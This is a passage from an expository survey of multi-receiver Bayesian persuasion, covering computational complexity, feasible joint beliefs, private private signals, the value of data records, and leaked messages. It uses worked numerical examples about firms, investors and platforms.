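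For private signals, Bergemann and Morris's linear programme can be solved efficiently relative to the size of a full table of everyone's payoffs. But with *n* players and two actions each, that table has 2ⁿ rows for each state. Grouping receivers into types, as Shaki and colleagues do, avoids writing out the table. A navigation app, for example, might treat all drivers with the same origin and destination as one type. If payoffs depend only on how many receivers of each type take each action, two types of ten receivers each, with two actions, have 11 × 11 = 121 possible outcomes per state instead of about a million.

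With private signals, the sender also has to decide who gets which recommendation. Shaki and colleagues let her choose only how many receivers of each type get each recommendation, and then assign the recommendations at random within each type, much as the harbour master chose at random which boat would fish heavily. They prove that she loses nothing this way. If only one receiver at a time can disobey, the method runs in polynomial time when the numbers of types and actions are fixed.

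When groups of receivers can disobey together, the rule that recommendations are enough no longer holds. Suppose the sender wants two receivers to choose action A, which gives each a small payoff. If one switches to B and the other to C, one gets 10 and the other gets nothing, depending on the state. Receivers who don't know the state each expect 5 from switching, so they switch together, but if they know the state, the one who would get nothing refuses. The sender must therefore reveal the state, even though she recommends A in both states.

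Each recommendation must now include enough information to show why every possible group deviation would fail. Shaki and colleagues prove that their method still runs in polynomial time if the numbers of types and actions and the maximum size of a deviating group are all fixed. But the method is practical only when these numbers are very small. For public signals with two types, two actions and deviations by pairs, their programme has up to 729 versions of each recommendation. With three actions, it can have more than 10³¹. If the size of the deviating group can grow with the problem, finding the best policy is NP-hard for both public and private signals.

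### Receivers who move in turn

Celli, Coniglio and Gatti (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Sequential Games*, study receivers who act one after another, possibly without seeing everything that has happened. The sender must recommend to each receiver a plan that gives an action for every situation that might arise. A receiver with two actions in each of twenty situations has about a million plans, so the programme can become huge even with one receiver. The number of states also grows quickly, because each action's unknown payoffs are drawn independently of the others.

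In this setting, finding the best policy that receivers will obey after hearing their recommendations is #P-hard even with one receiver, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Celli and colleagues therefore use the weaker condition from the navigation example, under which receivers commit to following the advice before they hear it.

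This condition also lets the sender achieve more. In an example based on theirs, an established firm advises a possible entrant to a market that is easy with probability 0.3 and hard otherwise. The established firm gets 1 if the entrant stays out, −1 if the entrant enters, and 0 if the entrant proposes a partnership. The entrant gets 2 from entering an easy market and −2 from entering a hard one. It gets 1 from proposing a partnership in an easy market and 0 in a hard one, and it always gets 0 from staying out.

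The established firm can recommend staying out whenever the market is hard, and recommend "enter" or "stay out" with equal probability when it is easy. This earns it 0.7 on average. The entrant expects 0.3, as much as it could get without advice, so it is willing to commit to following the recommendations. But once it hears "stay out", it would rather propose a partnership, which loses nothing if the market is hard and earns something if it is easy. If the entrant can change its mind at that point, the established firm can earn at most 0.55. The weaker condition is therefore enough only if something holds receivers to their commitment, such as a contract or a concern for their reputation.

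When two receivers commit in this way, Celli and colleagues can find the best policy in polynomial time. They treat chance as an extra player with fixed probabilities, so they can replace the huge list of states with a short one. They then solve the dual programme by searching for violated constraints, as Dughmi and Xu do. For each way the game could end, they find the worst violation by working backwards through each receiver's decisions separately.

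With three or more receivers, the problem is NP-hard. The hardness comes from games with many decisions, so short games may still be solvable. For example, if three receivers each face five two-way choices, each receiver has 32 plans. Together they have 32,768 combinations of plans, few enough to list in full if there are only a handful of states.

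## Which combinations of private beliefs can a sender create?

Recommending actions works well when receivers have few actions to choose from. But an investor, for example, can buy any number of shares, so the sender would need a separate recommendation for each number. If receivers do not affect one another, she can plan in terms of beliefs instead, because each receiver's belief about the state determines what he does. With one receiver, she can produce any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, but with several, there are further limits on which combinations of beliefs she can create.

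### Why averaging to the prior is not enough

Two investors, Fay and Gus, think a new drug is equally likely to work or fail. A broker wants them to disagree as much as possible. Ideally, half the time Fay would be certain the drug works and Gus certain it fails, and the other half the reverse. Each investor's beliefs would average to one half, so the broker could produce them in either investor alone, but not in both together. One investor would always be certain of something false, which never happens to someone who updates correctly.

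Milder disagreement can also be impossible. Suppose Fay gives the drug a 0.6 chance of working exactly when Gus gives it a 0.4 chance. When Fay's belief is 0.6, the drug must work 60 percent of the time. But Gus's belief is 0.4 on those same occasions, so the drug must also work 40 percent of the time.

The broker can get fairly close to this, though. Take 100 drugs, of which 50 work, and suppose each investor's belief is 0.6 for half of them and 0.4 for the rest. Each investor then leans the wrong way on 20 of the drugs that work and 20 of those that fail. If the broker ensures that they never both lean the wrong way on the same drug, they disagree about 80 of the 100. With beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1, each leans the wrong way on only 10 drugs, so they can disagree about at most 20. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) shows that, in general, if the beliefs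 are *r* and 1 − *r*, the investors must agree on at least a fraction 2*r* − 1 of the drugs.

### The condition for two receivers

In 1995, Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera found a condition that covers every case with two receivers and two states. Let *x* be Fay's belief that the drug works and *y* be Gus's. A joint distribution *P* of these beliefs is possible if and only if, for every set *A* of beliefs Fay might hold and every set *B* of beliefs Gus might hold,

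*P*(*x* in *A*, *y* not in *B*) ≥ Σ *x* *P*(*x*) − Σ *y* *P*(*y*) ≥ −*P*(*x* not in *A*, *y* in *B*).

Fay's sum runs over the beliefs in *A* and Gus's over those in *B*. (Integrals replace the sums if beliefs vary continuously.)

Fay's sum is the probability that her belief is in *A* and the drug works, because when she gives a drug a chance *x* of working, it works with probability *x*. Gus's sum is the corresponding probability for his belief and *B*. A working drug counts towards her sum but not his only if her belief is in *A* and his is not in *B*, so her sum can exceed his by at most the probability of that combination. The right-hand inequality follows in the same way with the investors swapped.

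To apply this to beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1, let *A* contain only 0.9 and *B* only 0.1. Fay's sum is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and Gus's is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The difference is 0.4, so both investors must hold 0.9 at the same time in at least 40 percent of cases. They must both hold 0.1 equally often, so they can disagree in at most 20 percent of cases, as before.

This reasoning shows only that the condition is necessary. Dawid and colleagues proved that it is also sufficient, using a theorem about when a joint distribution with given individual distributions exists. If each investor has four possible beliefs, testing the condition requires checking 256 pairs of sets, and Arieli and colleagues show that checking only intervals is not enough.

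They also connect the condition to Aumann's 1976 theorem about "agreeing to disagree". Aumann proved that if two people start with the same prior and their posteriors are common knowledge, the posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both posteriors, knows that the other knows them, and so on. In the inequality, this corresponds to the case where Fay's belief is in *A* exactly when Gus's is in *B*. Both outer terms are then zero, so the investors' average beliefs on those occasions must be the same. If these two events only roughly coincide, the averages can differ a little.

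### Larger groups

With three or more receivers, the group's beliefs can be impossible even if every pair satisfies this condition. Arieli and colleagues find the right condition by imagining a dealer in shares that pay 1 if the drug works and 0 if it fails. The dealer knows everyone's beliefs and trades with each investor at a price equal to that investor's belief. How much he trades with an investor, if at all, depends only on that investor's belief, so the offer tells the investor nothing new. Every investor therefore breaks even on average, and so must the dealer. The beliefs are impossible if some trading rule would give him an average profit even when he has to pay 1 for each share he sells beyond those he buys, and any shares he has left over are worthless. Arieli and colleagues also prove that if no such rule exists, some policy produces the beliefs.

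For example, any two investors can have beliefs that are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, but three cannot, because the dealer could profit by trading with them. He could sell a share to everyone with a belief above ⅔ and buy one from everyone with a belief below ⅓. On average, he would take in ⅔ more than he paid out and supply 5/9 of a share from his own stock. Supplying it would cost him at most 5/9 on average, leaving an average profit of at least 1/9.

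The problem is much simpler if only the number of receivers with each belief matters, and not who they are. Arieli and Babichenko (2022), in *A Population's Feasible Posterior Beliefs*, give an example with nine receivers, two equally likely states and posteriors that are always ¼ or ¾. When the drug works, each receiver is optimistic (has a belief of ¾) with probability ¾, so the average number of optimists must be 6.75. The number of optimists therefore can't be uniformly distributed from 1 to 8, because even if the four highest numbers occurred only when the drug worked, they would average 6.5. If the number ranges uniformly from 0 to 9, the highest five average 7, and the sender can produce this distribution. She draws the number from a distribution that depends on the state, then picks that many receivers at random to hear good news.

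### How far apart the sender can drive two receivers

Herings, Karos and Kerman (2023) prove in *Belief inducibility and informativeness* that, with any number of states, a combination of beliefs can occur if and only if there is some state that every receiver considers possible. Fay can therefore be certain that the drug works while Gus is 99.9 percent sure that it fails, although this can't happen often.

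The broker can maximise the average gap between the investors' beliefs by telling one investor everything and the other nothing. Burdzy and Pitman (2019) report in *Bounds on the probability of radically different opinions* that the average gap is at most 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the prior. With an even prior this bound is ½, and the broker's policy reaches it because the gap is always exactly ½.

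The same policy maximises the average squared gap, and Arieli and colleagues prove this geometrically. They represent each investor's belief as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between the beliefs. One fixed point represents the belief of someone who knows nothing, and another the belief of someone who knows the state. An investor's error is uncorrelated with her belief, so the lines from her point to these two points meet at a right angle. Her point therefore lies on the sphere whose diameter joins the two fixed points. No two points on a sphere are further apart than the ends of a diameter, so no policy produces a larger average squared gap than telling one investor the state and the other nothing.

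If a sender cares mostly about extreme disagreement, her best policy will often leave the investors in agreement. When the prior is even and she wants to maximise the average of the gap raised to some power, telling only one investor is best for powers up to about 2.26. Kravchenko (2024) found the maximum for all higher powers in *Coherent distributions*. The table compares three policies for the cubed gap.

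| Policy | Gap when they disagree | How often they disagree | Average cubed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell one investor everything | 0.50 | always | 0.125 |
| Give bad news to one investor only | 0.67 | 50% | 0.148 |
| Best policy | 0.78 | 35% | 0.171 |

Under the middle policy, the broker tells both investors "promising" if the drug works. If it fails, she tells one of them, chosen at random, that it fails and tells the other "promising". The best policy treats the two states symmetrically. If the drug works, she tells both investors "promising" 65 percent of the time. The other 35 percent of the time, she tells one that it works and the other "doubtful". If the drug fails, she tells both "doubtful" 65 percent of the time, and otherwise tells one that it fails and the other "promising".

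Burdzy and Pitman show that, whatever the prior, two receivers' beliefs differ by 0.9 or more with probability at most 2/11, or about 18 percent. The middle policy reaches this limit when the drug works with probability 9/11. *Contradictory predictions with multiple agents* (2022) extends the limit to larger groups, where it grows almost linearly with the number of receivers. Arieli and Babichenko find that in a group with an even number of receivers, the variance of beliefs is greatest when half learn the state and the other half learn nothing.

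Making receivers' beliefs differ can be profitable if the receivers are naive. In *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions*, Arieli and colleagues describe a retailer who knows the value of an antique and can buy it from its owner to sell to a customer. Suppose the antique is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. The retailer should tell the owner the truth and the customer nothing. If the antique is worthless, the owner sells it for 0 and the customer pays 0.5. This happens half the time, so the retailer earns 0.25 on average. A customer who realised that the retailer only sells worthless antiques would refuse to buy.

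The broker might instead want the investors' beliefs to move in opposite directions. With an even prior, the covariance of their beliefs can be as low as −1/32. She achieves this by sending Fay a message that is right three-quarters of the time, and telling Gus the truth when Fay's message is wrong and nothing otherwise. Kravchenko gives the lowest covariance for every prior.

### Private private signals

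A consultant who advises competing firms may want to inform each of them about the market without revealing what she told the others. Sending each firm the result of a separate test would not achieve this. For example, if Fay's test of a drug is favourable, the drug probably works, so Gus's test is probably favourable too.

Signals are called private private if they are informative about the state but independent of each other. The following eight equally likely cases show how two signals can meet both conditions.

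| Fay hears | Gus hears | Drug works | Drug fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| good news | good news | 2 | 0 |
| good news | bad news | 1 | 1 |
| bad news | good news | 1 | 1 |
| bad news | bad news | 0 | 2 |

An investor who hears good news gives the drug a ¾ chance of working. But whatever Fay hears, Gus is equally likely to have heard good or bad news. With an even prior, two equally accurate signals with two possible messages each can't be more accurate than this if they are independent of each other.

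The broker can still tell Gus more without affecting Fay. *Private Private Information* (He, Sandomirskiy and Tamuz, 2021) shows how to find the most informative signal for one receiver that is independent of the other's fixed signal, when there are two states. If Fay's belief is *x* and the drug works, the broker draws a number uniformly between 1 − *x* and 1 and gives it to Gus. If the drug fails, she draws it uniformly between 0 and 1 − *x*. Given what Fay has heard, the drug works with probability *x*, so Gus's number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and reveals nothing about her message. No other signal independent of Fay's would be more useful to Gus, whatever decision he faces.

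In the example, this means the sender tells Gus the truth whenever Fay's message is wrong and a third of the time when it is right, and otherwise tells him nothing. Gus now knows the state half the time. The disclosures made when Fay's message is right make his signal independent of hers, and the lowest-covariance policy omits them.

The same method works when Fay's signal is a fact that must stay secret. For example, an employer might want to know whether a job applicant is qualified, in a field where qualification correlates with age. The method gives the most informative recommendation that reveals nothing about the applicant's age. With three or more states, the best recommendation may depend on how the employer will use it.

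Privacy limits how much the receivers can learn in total. Whether the drug works is one bit of information if both outcomes are equally likely. Fay's message gives her about 0.19 bits, and Gus's improved signal gives him 0.5. Kevin He and colleagues prove that the total is at most one bit, and less than one if both receivers learn something. Without the privacy requirement, each could learn the whole bit.

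The loss also makes the investors' decisions worse. Suppose each investor gains 1 for guessing the state correctly and loses 1 for guessing wrong. If both know the state, they earn 2 in total, and if only one does, they earn 1. With the best private private signals, they earn about 1.17. Under these signals, both investors hear "promising" if the drug works. If it fails, the broker reveals the failure only to Fay 41 percent of the time, only to Gus 41 percent of the time, and to both the rest of the time. An investor who hears "promising" believes there is about a 71 percent chance that the drug works.

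Independence is harder to maintain in larger groups. If three investors each see a different fair coin toss, and the state is whatever most of the tosses show, their signals are independent and each is right three-quarters of the time. Four investors can't all have independent signals that accurate. An average of three of them would have to be optimistic when the drug worked. But the number of optimists would have the same distribution as the number of heads in four fair tosses, and the highest half of that distribution averages 2.75, so the average when the drug worked couldn't be higher than that. Arieli and colleagues prove that, however weak an informative signal is, the investors' signals can't all be independent if the group is large enough.

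### Matching beliefs state by state

The limits on joint beliefs are much simpler if the sender plans for each state separately. In *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions*, Arieli and colleagues prove that within a state, she can combine the receivers' beliefs in any way, as long as each receiver, taken alone, holds each belief as often as Bayes' rule requires in that state. For instance, an investor who holds a belief of 0.9 half the time must hold it for 90 percent of working drugs and 10 percent of failing ones. The complicated inequality for two receivers appears only when the states are merged.

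The sender can therefore solve her problem in two steps. She chooses a distribution of beliefs for each receiver, as in the one-receiver case, and then decides in each state which of Fay's beliefs to pair with which of Gus's. The pairing step is an optimal transport problem. In the classic version, mines have fixed outputs and factories have fixed needs, and the problem is to choose which mine supplies which factory so as to minimise the total transport cost. Here Fay's beliefs replace the mines, Gus's replace the factories, and the sender chooses the pairs to maximise her payoff.

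If the sender's payoff is supermodular in the receivers' beliefs, she should pair high beliefs with high beliefs. Suppose Fay and Gus work on a joint project, each puts in effort equal to their belief that it will succeed, and the sender's payoff is the product of their efforts. Suppose also that in one state, Fay's belief is 0.9 when Gus's is 0.4, and, equally often, hers is 0.1 when his is 0.6. The payoffs add up to 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42. If the sender swaps Gus's two messages, the pairs become 0.9 with 0.6 and 0.1 with 0.4, and the total rises to 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58. Each receiver still gets each message as often as before in that state, so the messages lead to the same beliefs. The sender can keep making such swaps until, in every state, Fay's and Gus's beliefs are matched in order from highest to lowest. If both have the same distribution of beliefs, they then always agree, which is why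 the team leader with identical workers could speak to all of them at once.

With other payoffs, the sender should do the opposite. Suppose good and bad projects are equally likely, and a manager wants at least one of her two workers to stay optimistic when a project is going badly. She should use the same coin-toss policy as the government that needed only one investor, so that exactly one worker hears good news about each bad project and gives it a ⅔ chance of being good. With a public signal, both workers would hold the same belief, and the chance they gave a bad project of being good could average at most ½.

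## What is information worth to the sender?

The value of persuasion is the best payoff a sender can achieve by choosing what receivers learn, minus what she would get by saying nothing. In the original investment example, it is the full 0.775, because the firm never invests if the government says nothing. For the seller who counts sales to Ann, Ben and Cal, it is 2.25 sales per product with private signals and 1.95 with public ones.

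The value is never negative, because the sender can always stay silent. It is zero if receivers already do what she wants. For example, a firm that thought 70 percent of projects were good would invest in all of them unprompted, so the government would gain nothing. The value is also zero if receivers already know the state, or if any news that helped the sender would come with news that hurt her at least as much. On the one-receiver graph, the value is the height of the concavification above the original graph at the prior.

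### The price of one more project

The dual of the sender's linear programme shows which states produce the total value. It can assign each state a dual variable equal to the sender's gain from one more unit of that state. The dual variables in the section on computation were instead for including a receiver in a recommendation.

Suppose again that there are 100 good projects and 100 bad ones, and the firm makes 155 investments under the government's best policy. One more good project would add 1.55 investments, because the firm would invest in it and the 0.55 it earned would let the government recommend another 0.55 of a bad project. One more bad project would add no investments, because the government already recommends as many bad projects as the firm will accept.

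The dual finds these prices without first finding the policy. Let *v*(good) and *v*(bad) be the prices of the two kinds of project, and let λ be the price of loosening the obedience condition by one unit. The problem is to

minimise 100*v*(good) + 100*v*(bad), subject to *v*(good) ≥ 1 + 0.55λ and *v*(bad) ≥ 1 − λ,

with no price below zero. The 1 in each constraint is the investment itself, and the other term is its effect on the firm's willingness to obey. The solution is λ = 1, which gives prices of 1.55 and 0. A higher λ would raise the price of good projects without lowering that of bad ones. Cutting λ to 0.9 would save 5.5 on the good projects and add 10 on the bad ones. The prices account for the whole payoff, since 100 × 1.55 + 100 × 0 = 155.

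A larger share of good projects lowers the price of a good project and raises the price of a bad one. With 100 good projects and only 20 bad ones, for example, the firm invests in everything without advice, and both prices are 1.

A similar method works when the state is continuous. *Information Intermediaries in Monopolistic Screening* (2026) uses a price function to find what an intermediary should disclose. In one of its examples, the function equals the intermediary's payoff where she reveals the state. Where she pools states, the function is a straight line that touches her payoff curve at their average.

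### What one person's data is worth

*The Value of Data Records* (Galperti, Levkun and Perego, 2022) applies these prices to an online platform that holds a record on each buyer and decides what to tell a seller. Suppose the platform wants to maximise consumers' gains. In the earlier example with 180 customers, it can raise those gains from 60 to 120 by sorting the customers into three groups.

| Most the customer would pay | Average gain under that sorting | Price of the record |
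|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 1 |

Customers who would pay at most 1 never gain anything, but each of their records is worth 1 to the platform. Adding such a customer to the group with the lowest price makes a price of 1 more attractive to the seller. The platform can then add a customer who would otherwise have paid 2 to the same group, which saves that customer 1. Records of customers who would pay up to 3 are worth less than those customers gain, because including them gives the seller a reason to charge more.

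Galperti and colleagues call the gap between a record's price and the payoff the platform gets directly from that customer a pooling externality. It can arise even if one person's data reveals nothing about anyone else, because it comes from the platform's decision to withhold information. In the investment example, the externality is 0.55 for each good project and −0.55 for each bad one, which yields 0.55 of an investment on average but has a price of 0.

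Let *p* be the price the seller would charge without data. For this platform, the record of a customer who would pay *w* is worth *w* if *w* is below *p*, and *w* − *p* otherwise. In Galperti and colleagues' example, customers would pay 1, 2, 3 or 4 and the seller would charge 3 without data, so the four kinds of record are worth 1, 2, 0 and 1. The most valuable records belong to customers who would pay 2, and who would not buy at a price of 3.

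This matters for proposals to pay people for their data. If a court ordered the platform to pay customers in proportion to what it earned from each of them, those with low valuations would get too little and those with high valuations too much, relative to what their records contributed. Galperti and colleagues point out that whether the court should correct the difference is a separate question.

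If the platform weights the seller's profit at least as heavily as consumers' gains, it does best by telling the seller everything. Pooling externalities then don't arise, and each record is worth exactly what the platform earns from that customer.

### Buying more data

The prices also show when a sender gains by combining two databases. Suppose one government agency has 100 good and 100 bad projects, and another has 100 good and 20 bad. Separately, they get 155 and 120 investments. Together they have 200 good projects, which is enough to support 110 bad ones, so they get 310 investments instead of 275. The extra 35 are bad projects from the first agency that the second agency's good projects can support. Galperti and colleagues prove that merging two databases never hurts the sender and that, outside knife-edge cases, it helps exactly when the two databases give different prices.

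A sender can also learn more about the records she has. Suppose a platform has 170 customers who would each pay either 1 or 2. It knows that 20 would pay only 1 and that 50 would pay 2. It knows that 75 of the other 100 would pay 2, but not which 75. Without data, the seller charges 2 and consumers gain nothing.

The platform can put the 20 known low payers in a group with 40 of the unknown customers. The group then has about 30 low payers and 30 high payers, so the seller is just willing to charge 1, and consumers gain 30. If the platform knew what everyone would pay, it could group all 45 low payers with 45 high payers, and consumers would gain 45. Learning what the unknown customers would pay is therefore worth 15.

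But sometimes this knowledge is worth nothing. Suppose there are 40 known low payers, 60 known high payers and 20 unknown customers, 15 of whom would pay 2. The platform can put all the low payers in the cheap group by including the 40 it knows and every unknown customer. It then adds 30 known high payers, so the group has 45 of each kind. Consumers gain 45, the same as if the platform knew what every customer would pay, because it would hide the extra detail from the seller anyway.

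Galperti and colleagues prove that learning more about records never lowers the platform's total payoff if what it learns about one customer is independent of what it learns about others. If what it learns is correlated across customers and the seller can see how this changes the mix of records, the payoff can fall.

### Receivers who have their own information

A firm that runs its own test is harder to persuade, as we saw earlier. Suppose the test is right with probability *q* and the government can see the result. Bergemann and Morris show that the government can't push the chance of investment in a good project below

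*q* − (1 − *q*)/*x*.

With *q* = 0.8 and *x* = 0.55, this is 0.436. To see why, suppose there are 100 good and 100 bad projects. The test is favourable for 80 of the good ones and 20 of the bad ones, and the firm would invest in all 100 of these on its own. A government that wanted to prevent investment would have to make the firm willing to follow its advice to stay out. Staying out of the 20 bad projects saves the firm 20, so it will give up at most 20 in profits on good projects. At 0.55 per project, that is the profit on about 36 projects. The firm still invests in the other 44 good ones.

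As before, a weak test changes nothing. The test matters only if *q* is above 1/(1 + *x*), or about 0.645.

A government that wants investment also loses influence as the test improves. When *q* = 0.8, it can let the firm invest in all 100 projects with favourable results. Among the others, it recommends the 20 good ones and 11 of the 80 bad ones, for 131 investments in total. The table gives the results for other levels of accuracy.

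| Accuracy of the test | Chance of investment without advice | Chance with the best advice | Value of persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| 70% | 0.5 | 0.733 | 0.233 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 0.655 | 0.155 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.578 | 0.078 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Most of the fall between the first two rows occurs because the firm starts to invest on its own, not because it becomes harder to persuade. The firm's information can also make persuasion more valuable. It can never improve the government's best payoff, but it can lower the government's payoff from staying silent. For example, a government that wants to prevent investment gains nothing from persuading an uninformed firm, which stays out anyway. If the firm has a test that is right 80 percent of the time, the same government can cut the chance of investment from 0.5 to about 0.22.

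### Comparing information when there are many players

With one receiver, a standard way to compare two sources of information has two definitions, which David Blackwell showed to be equivalent in the early 1950s. One source is at least as good as another if it is at least as useful in every decision problem, or if we can reproduce the second source by adding noise to the first. Bergemann and Morris add a third equivalent definition, that a receiver with the better source obeys a smaller set of decision rules in every decision problem.

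The idea of usefulness doesn't carry over to games, because extra information can hurt the players. Extra information lets them fit their actions to the facts, but it also gives them more reasons to disobey a rule that would have benefited everyone. The skippers in the fishing example would earn less if each knew what the harbour master had told the other. Bayes correlated equilibrium isolates the effect of the players' extra information on obedience, because the sender can already supply any information they would find useful.

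Bergemann and Morris therefore generalise the version that involves adding noise. They call one information structure individually sufficient for another if players could receive signals from both, correlated in some way, such that once a player has seen his first signal, the second gives him no new information about the state or the other players' first signals. They prove that this holds exactly when, in every game, players with the second structure will obey every rule that players with the first will obey.

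Only what each player knows individually matters, not what the players could work out together. Suppose each of two firms gets a slip with a 0 or a 1 on it, and the project is good if the numbers match and bad otherwise. Each number is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether the project is good or bad. Together the slips reveal whether the project is good, but neither firm learns anything about it from its own slip. The government can therefore give advice that ignores the numbers and achieve exactly what it could if the firms had no slips.

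### When the sender cannot see what receivers know

So far, the government could see the firm's test result. Bergemann and Morris also consider a sender who has to ask receivers what they know, and one who can't ask. A receiver who is asked may lie. A sender who can't ask has to give advice for every possible result, such as "invest if your test was favourable". The receiver then also sees what the sender would have advised after other results, and may disobey because of this extra information.

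The government's best policy for *q* = 0.8 fails if the government can't see the firm's test result. A firm with a favourable test always hears "invest", so it learns nothing, while a firm with an unfavourable test gets accurate advice. The first firm would therefore claim that its test was unfavourable.

The government does best by rating each project "strong" or "weak", whatever the firm's test result. It rates 58 percent of good projects and 8 percent of bad ones as strong. The firm invests in every project rated strong, and in those rated weak only if its own test is favourable. The chance of investment is 0.59, compared with 0.655 if the government could see the test and 0.5 if it said nothing. Asking the firm for its result doesn't help the government, and Bergemann and Morris prove that it never does with one receiver, two actions and two states.

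Asking receivers to report their private information can help when there are several of them. Suppose two firms have their own tests, the first firm's test is more accurate, and the government wants both firms to follow that test. If *x* is close to 1, the first firm will report its result truthfully and both firms will obey. Without asking, the government can't make the second firm's action depend on the first firm's result.

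Kolotilin and colleagues find another case in which the sender gains nothing by asking the receiver for his private information. Their receiver chooses whether to act. If he acts, he gains the value of the state and pays a cost that only he knows. The state can take many values, and the cost is independent of it. The sender can always do as well by showing him the same report whatever his cost as by letting him choose from a menu of reports.

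Kolotilin and colleagues plot the receiver's expected payoff against his cost. Each way of choosing a report and responding to it gives a straight line on this graph, because a receiver who acts with a given probability incurs his cost with that probability. He picks the best line for his cost, so his payoff follows a convex curve. This curve lies between his payoff with no information and his payoff with full information. They show that every convex curve between these limits can be produced by a single report. The slope of the curve gives the probability that each type of receiver acts, so two policies with the same curve are equally good for the sender.

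One application is a government that decides which media outlets to allow. Each outlet praises the government when the state of affairs is above the outlet's standard and criticises it otherwise. When people's costs have a log-concave distribution, a class that includes many common bell-shaped distributions, the government does best to ban the outlets with the highest standards and allow the rest. It would gain nothing by limiting each person to one outlet of their choice.

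The result can fail if the receiver has three actions. Each type may then want to know where the state lies relative to a different pair of thresholds. A menu can tell each type about only his own two thresholds, but a single report that satisfied everyone would have to cover all of them. Some types would then learn more than the sender wants.

### Asking can make the problem easier

Asking a receiver for his type can make the sender's policy easier to find, even where it adds little to her payoff. Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design*, study a receiver whose payoffs depend on a type that the sender doesn't know, though she knows how likely each type is. Guaranteeing any fixed fraction of her best payoff is NP-hard if she can't ask, even with one receiver, but she can find the best menu in polynomial time if she can ask by offering one policy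 for each type.

The difference comes from the number of signals the sender needs. Without a menu, each signal has to specify what every type will do, and ten types with three actions give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. With a menu, each type's policy needs only three recommendations, or thirty in all.

Three are enough because the sender can merge each type's signals into recommendations, just as she can when she knows the type. Merging never gives a type a new reason to pretend to be another, because it makes the information he would get by lying less detailed.

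Castiglioni and colleagues extend this to many receivers who have two actions each and don't affect one another. The sender offers each receiver a menu, hears all the reports, and then decides how to correlate the recommendations. She can find the best policy efficiently if her payoff is supermodular or anonymous, and can get about 63 percent of the maximum, less a small loss, if it is submodular. These results are nearly the same as when she knows everyone's type, but the running time also grows with the number of combinations of types that might occur, which can be huge for a large group. A sender who can't ask receivers about their types may still be able to learn about them over time from their actions.

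### What happens when people control their data

Asking people for information works badly when they all want the sender to believe the same thing. Galperti and Perego (2023) study this in *Privacy and the Value of Data*, using a platform that maximises consumers' gains. An example is the earlier platform with 20 known low payers, 50 known high payers and 100 customers with uninformative records.

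| What the platform can do | Consumers' total gain | Price of a low payer's record |
|---|---|---|
| See every record | 30 | 1.5 |
| Use records that customers choose to disclose | 25 | 1.25 |
| Rely on what customers say | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, customers can hide their records but can't falsify them. A known high payer could hide her record and pass for an unknown customer, so the platform has to offer her at least as good a chance of the low price as an unknown customer gets. It puts 10 known high payers and 20 unknown customers in the cheap group with the 20 low payers. Letting customers hide their records therefore raises the chance of being in that group from 0 to 20 percent for known high payers, but lowers it from 40 to 20 percent for unknown customers, who have no records to hide.

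In the last row, everyone says whatever is most likely to get the low price. The platform learns nothing from the reports, so the seller charges everyone 2.

Giving customers control sometimes makes data more valuable. With 60 low payers instead of 20, letting customers hide their records would raise the price of a low payer's record from 1 to 1.25, although consumers' total gain would still fall.

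### Who gains from which information

The result on price discrimination by Bergemann, Brooks and Morris shows what different senders could gain. With consumers' total gain on the horizontal axis and the seller's profit on the vertical axis, the possible outcomes for the 180 customers form a triangle with corners at (0, 240), (120, 240) and (0, 360). If the seller has no data, the outcome is (60, 240), halfway along the bottom edge.

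| What the sender wants | Consumers' gain | Seller's profit | Value of persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher gains for consumers | 120 | 240 | 60 |
| Higher profit | 0 | 360 | 120 |
| Higher total gains | 0 to 120 | 360 minus consumers' gain | 60 |
| Lower total gains | 0 | 240 | 60 |
| Lower profit | 0 to 120 | 240 | 0 |

A sender whose only goal is to lower the seller's profit gains nothing by revealing information, because the profit is already at its minimum without it. Every other sender can benefit from revealing information, including any who puts some weight on consumers' gains, whether she wants to raise or lower them.

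The map also shows why a platform that cares about both sides switches abruptly between policies as its priorities shift. With a weight of 0.4 on profit and 0.6 on consumers' gains, it values the corner that is best for consumers at 168 and full disclosure at 144. With the weights reversed, the values are 192 and 216. It switches when the weights are equal, at which point it is indifferent between all the outcomes on the edge joining the two corners.

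## What if signals leak, agents coordinate differently or the sender cannot commit?

The sender's gains from private signals depend on three assumptions: messages stay private, receivers play the equilibrium she intends, and she follows the policy she announced. If any assumption fails, she can lose much of those gains.

### One overheard message

Suppose the seller from the earlier examples has only two buyers, Ann and Cal, with persuasion levels of 0.7 and 0.3. Out of 100 good products and 100 bad ones, she recommends all the good ones and 30 bad ones to both buyers, and another 40 bad ones to Ann alone. She makes 300 sales, and both buyers just break even.

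Now suppose Ann can see Cal's messages. When she sees "refuse", she knows the product is bad, so she no longer buys the 40 bad products that the seller recommends only to her. Sales fall to 260, the most the seller could achieve with a public announcement.

No other policy would sell more while Ann can see Cal's messages. To sell Ann bad products that Cal refuses, the seller would have to advise Cal against some good products too. A good product that she recommends to both buyers leads to 2.6 sales, because each buyer buys it and also accepts 0.3 of a bad product, while one that she recommends only to Ann leads to 1.7.

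If Cal sees Ann's messages instead, the seller loses nothing. Ann hears "buy" whenever Cal does, so Cal learns nothing new from her message when he is told to buy.

Haghtalab and colleagues prove that whenever the sender's payoff is supermodular and persuasion levels differ, a single leak can undo obedience under Arieli and Babichenko's best private policy.

### Policies that survive any leak

In the first of their two models, Haghtalab and colleagues look for policies that work even under the worst possible leaks. A receiver who hears "adopt" must still be willing to adopt after seeing any *k* of the other receivers' messages. Receivers who hear "refuse" may change their minds, since extra adopters never hurt the sender.

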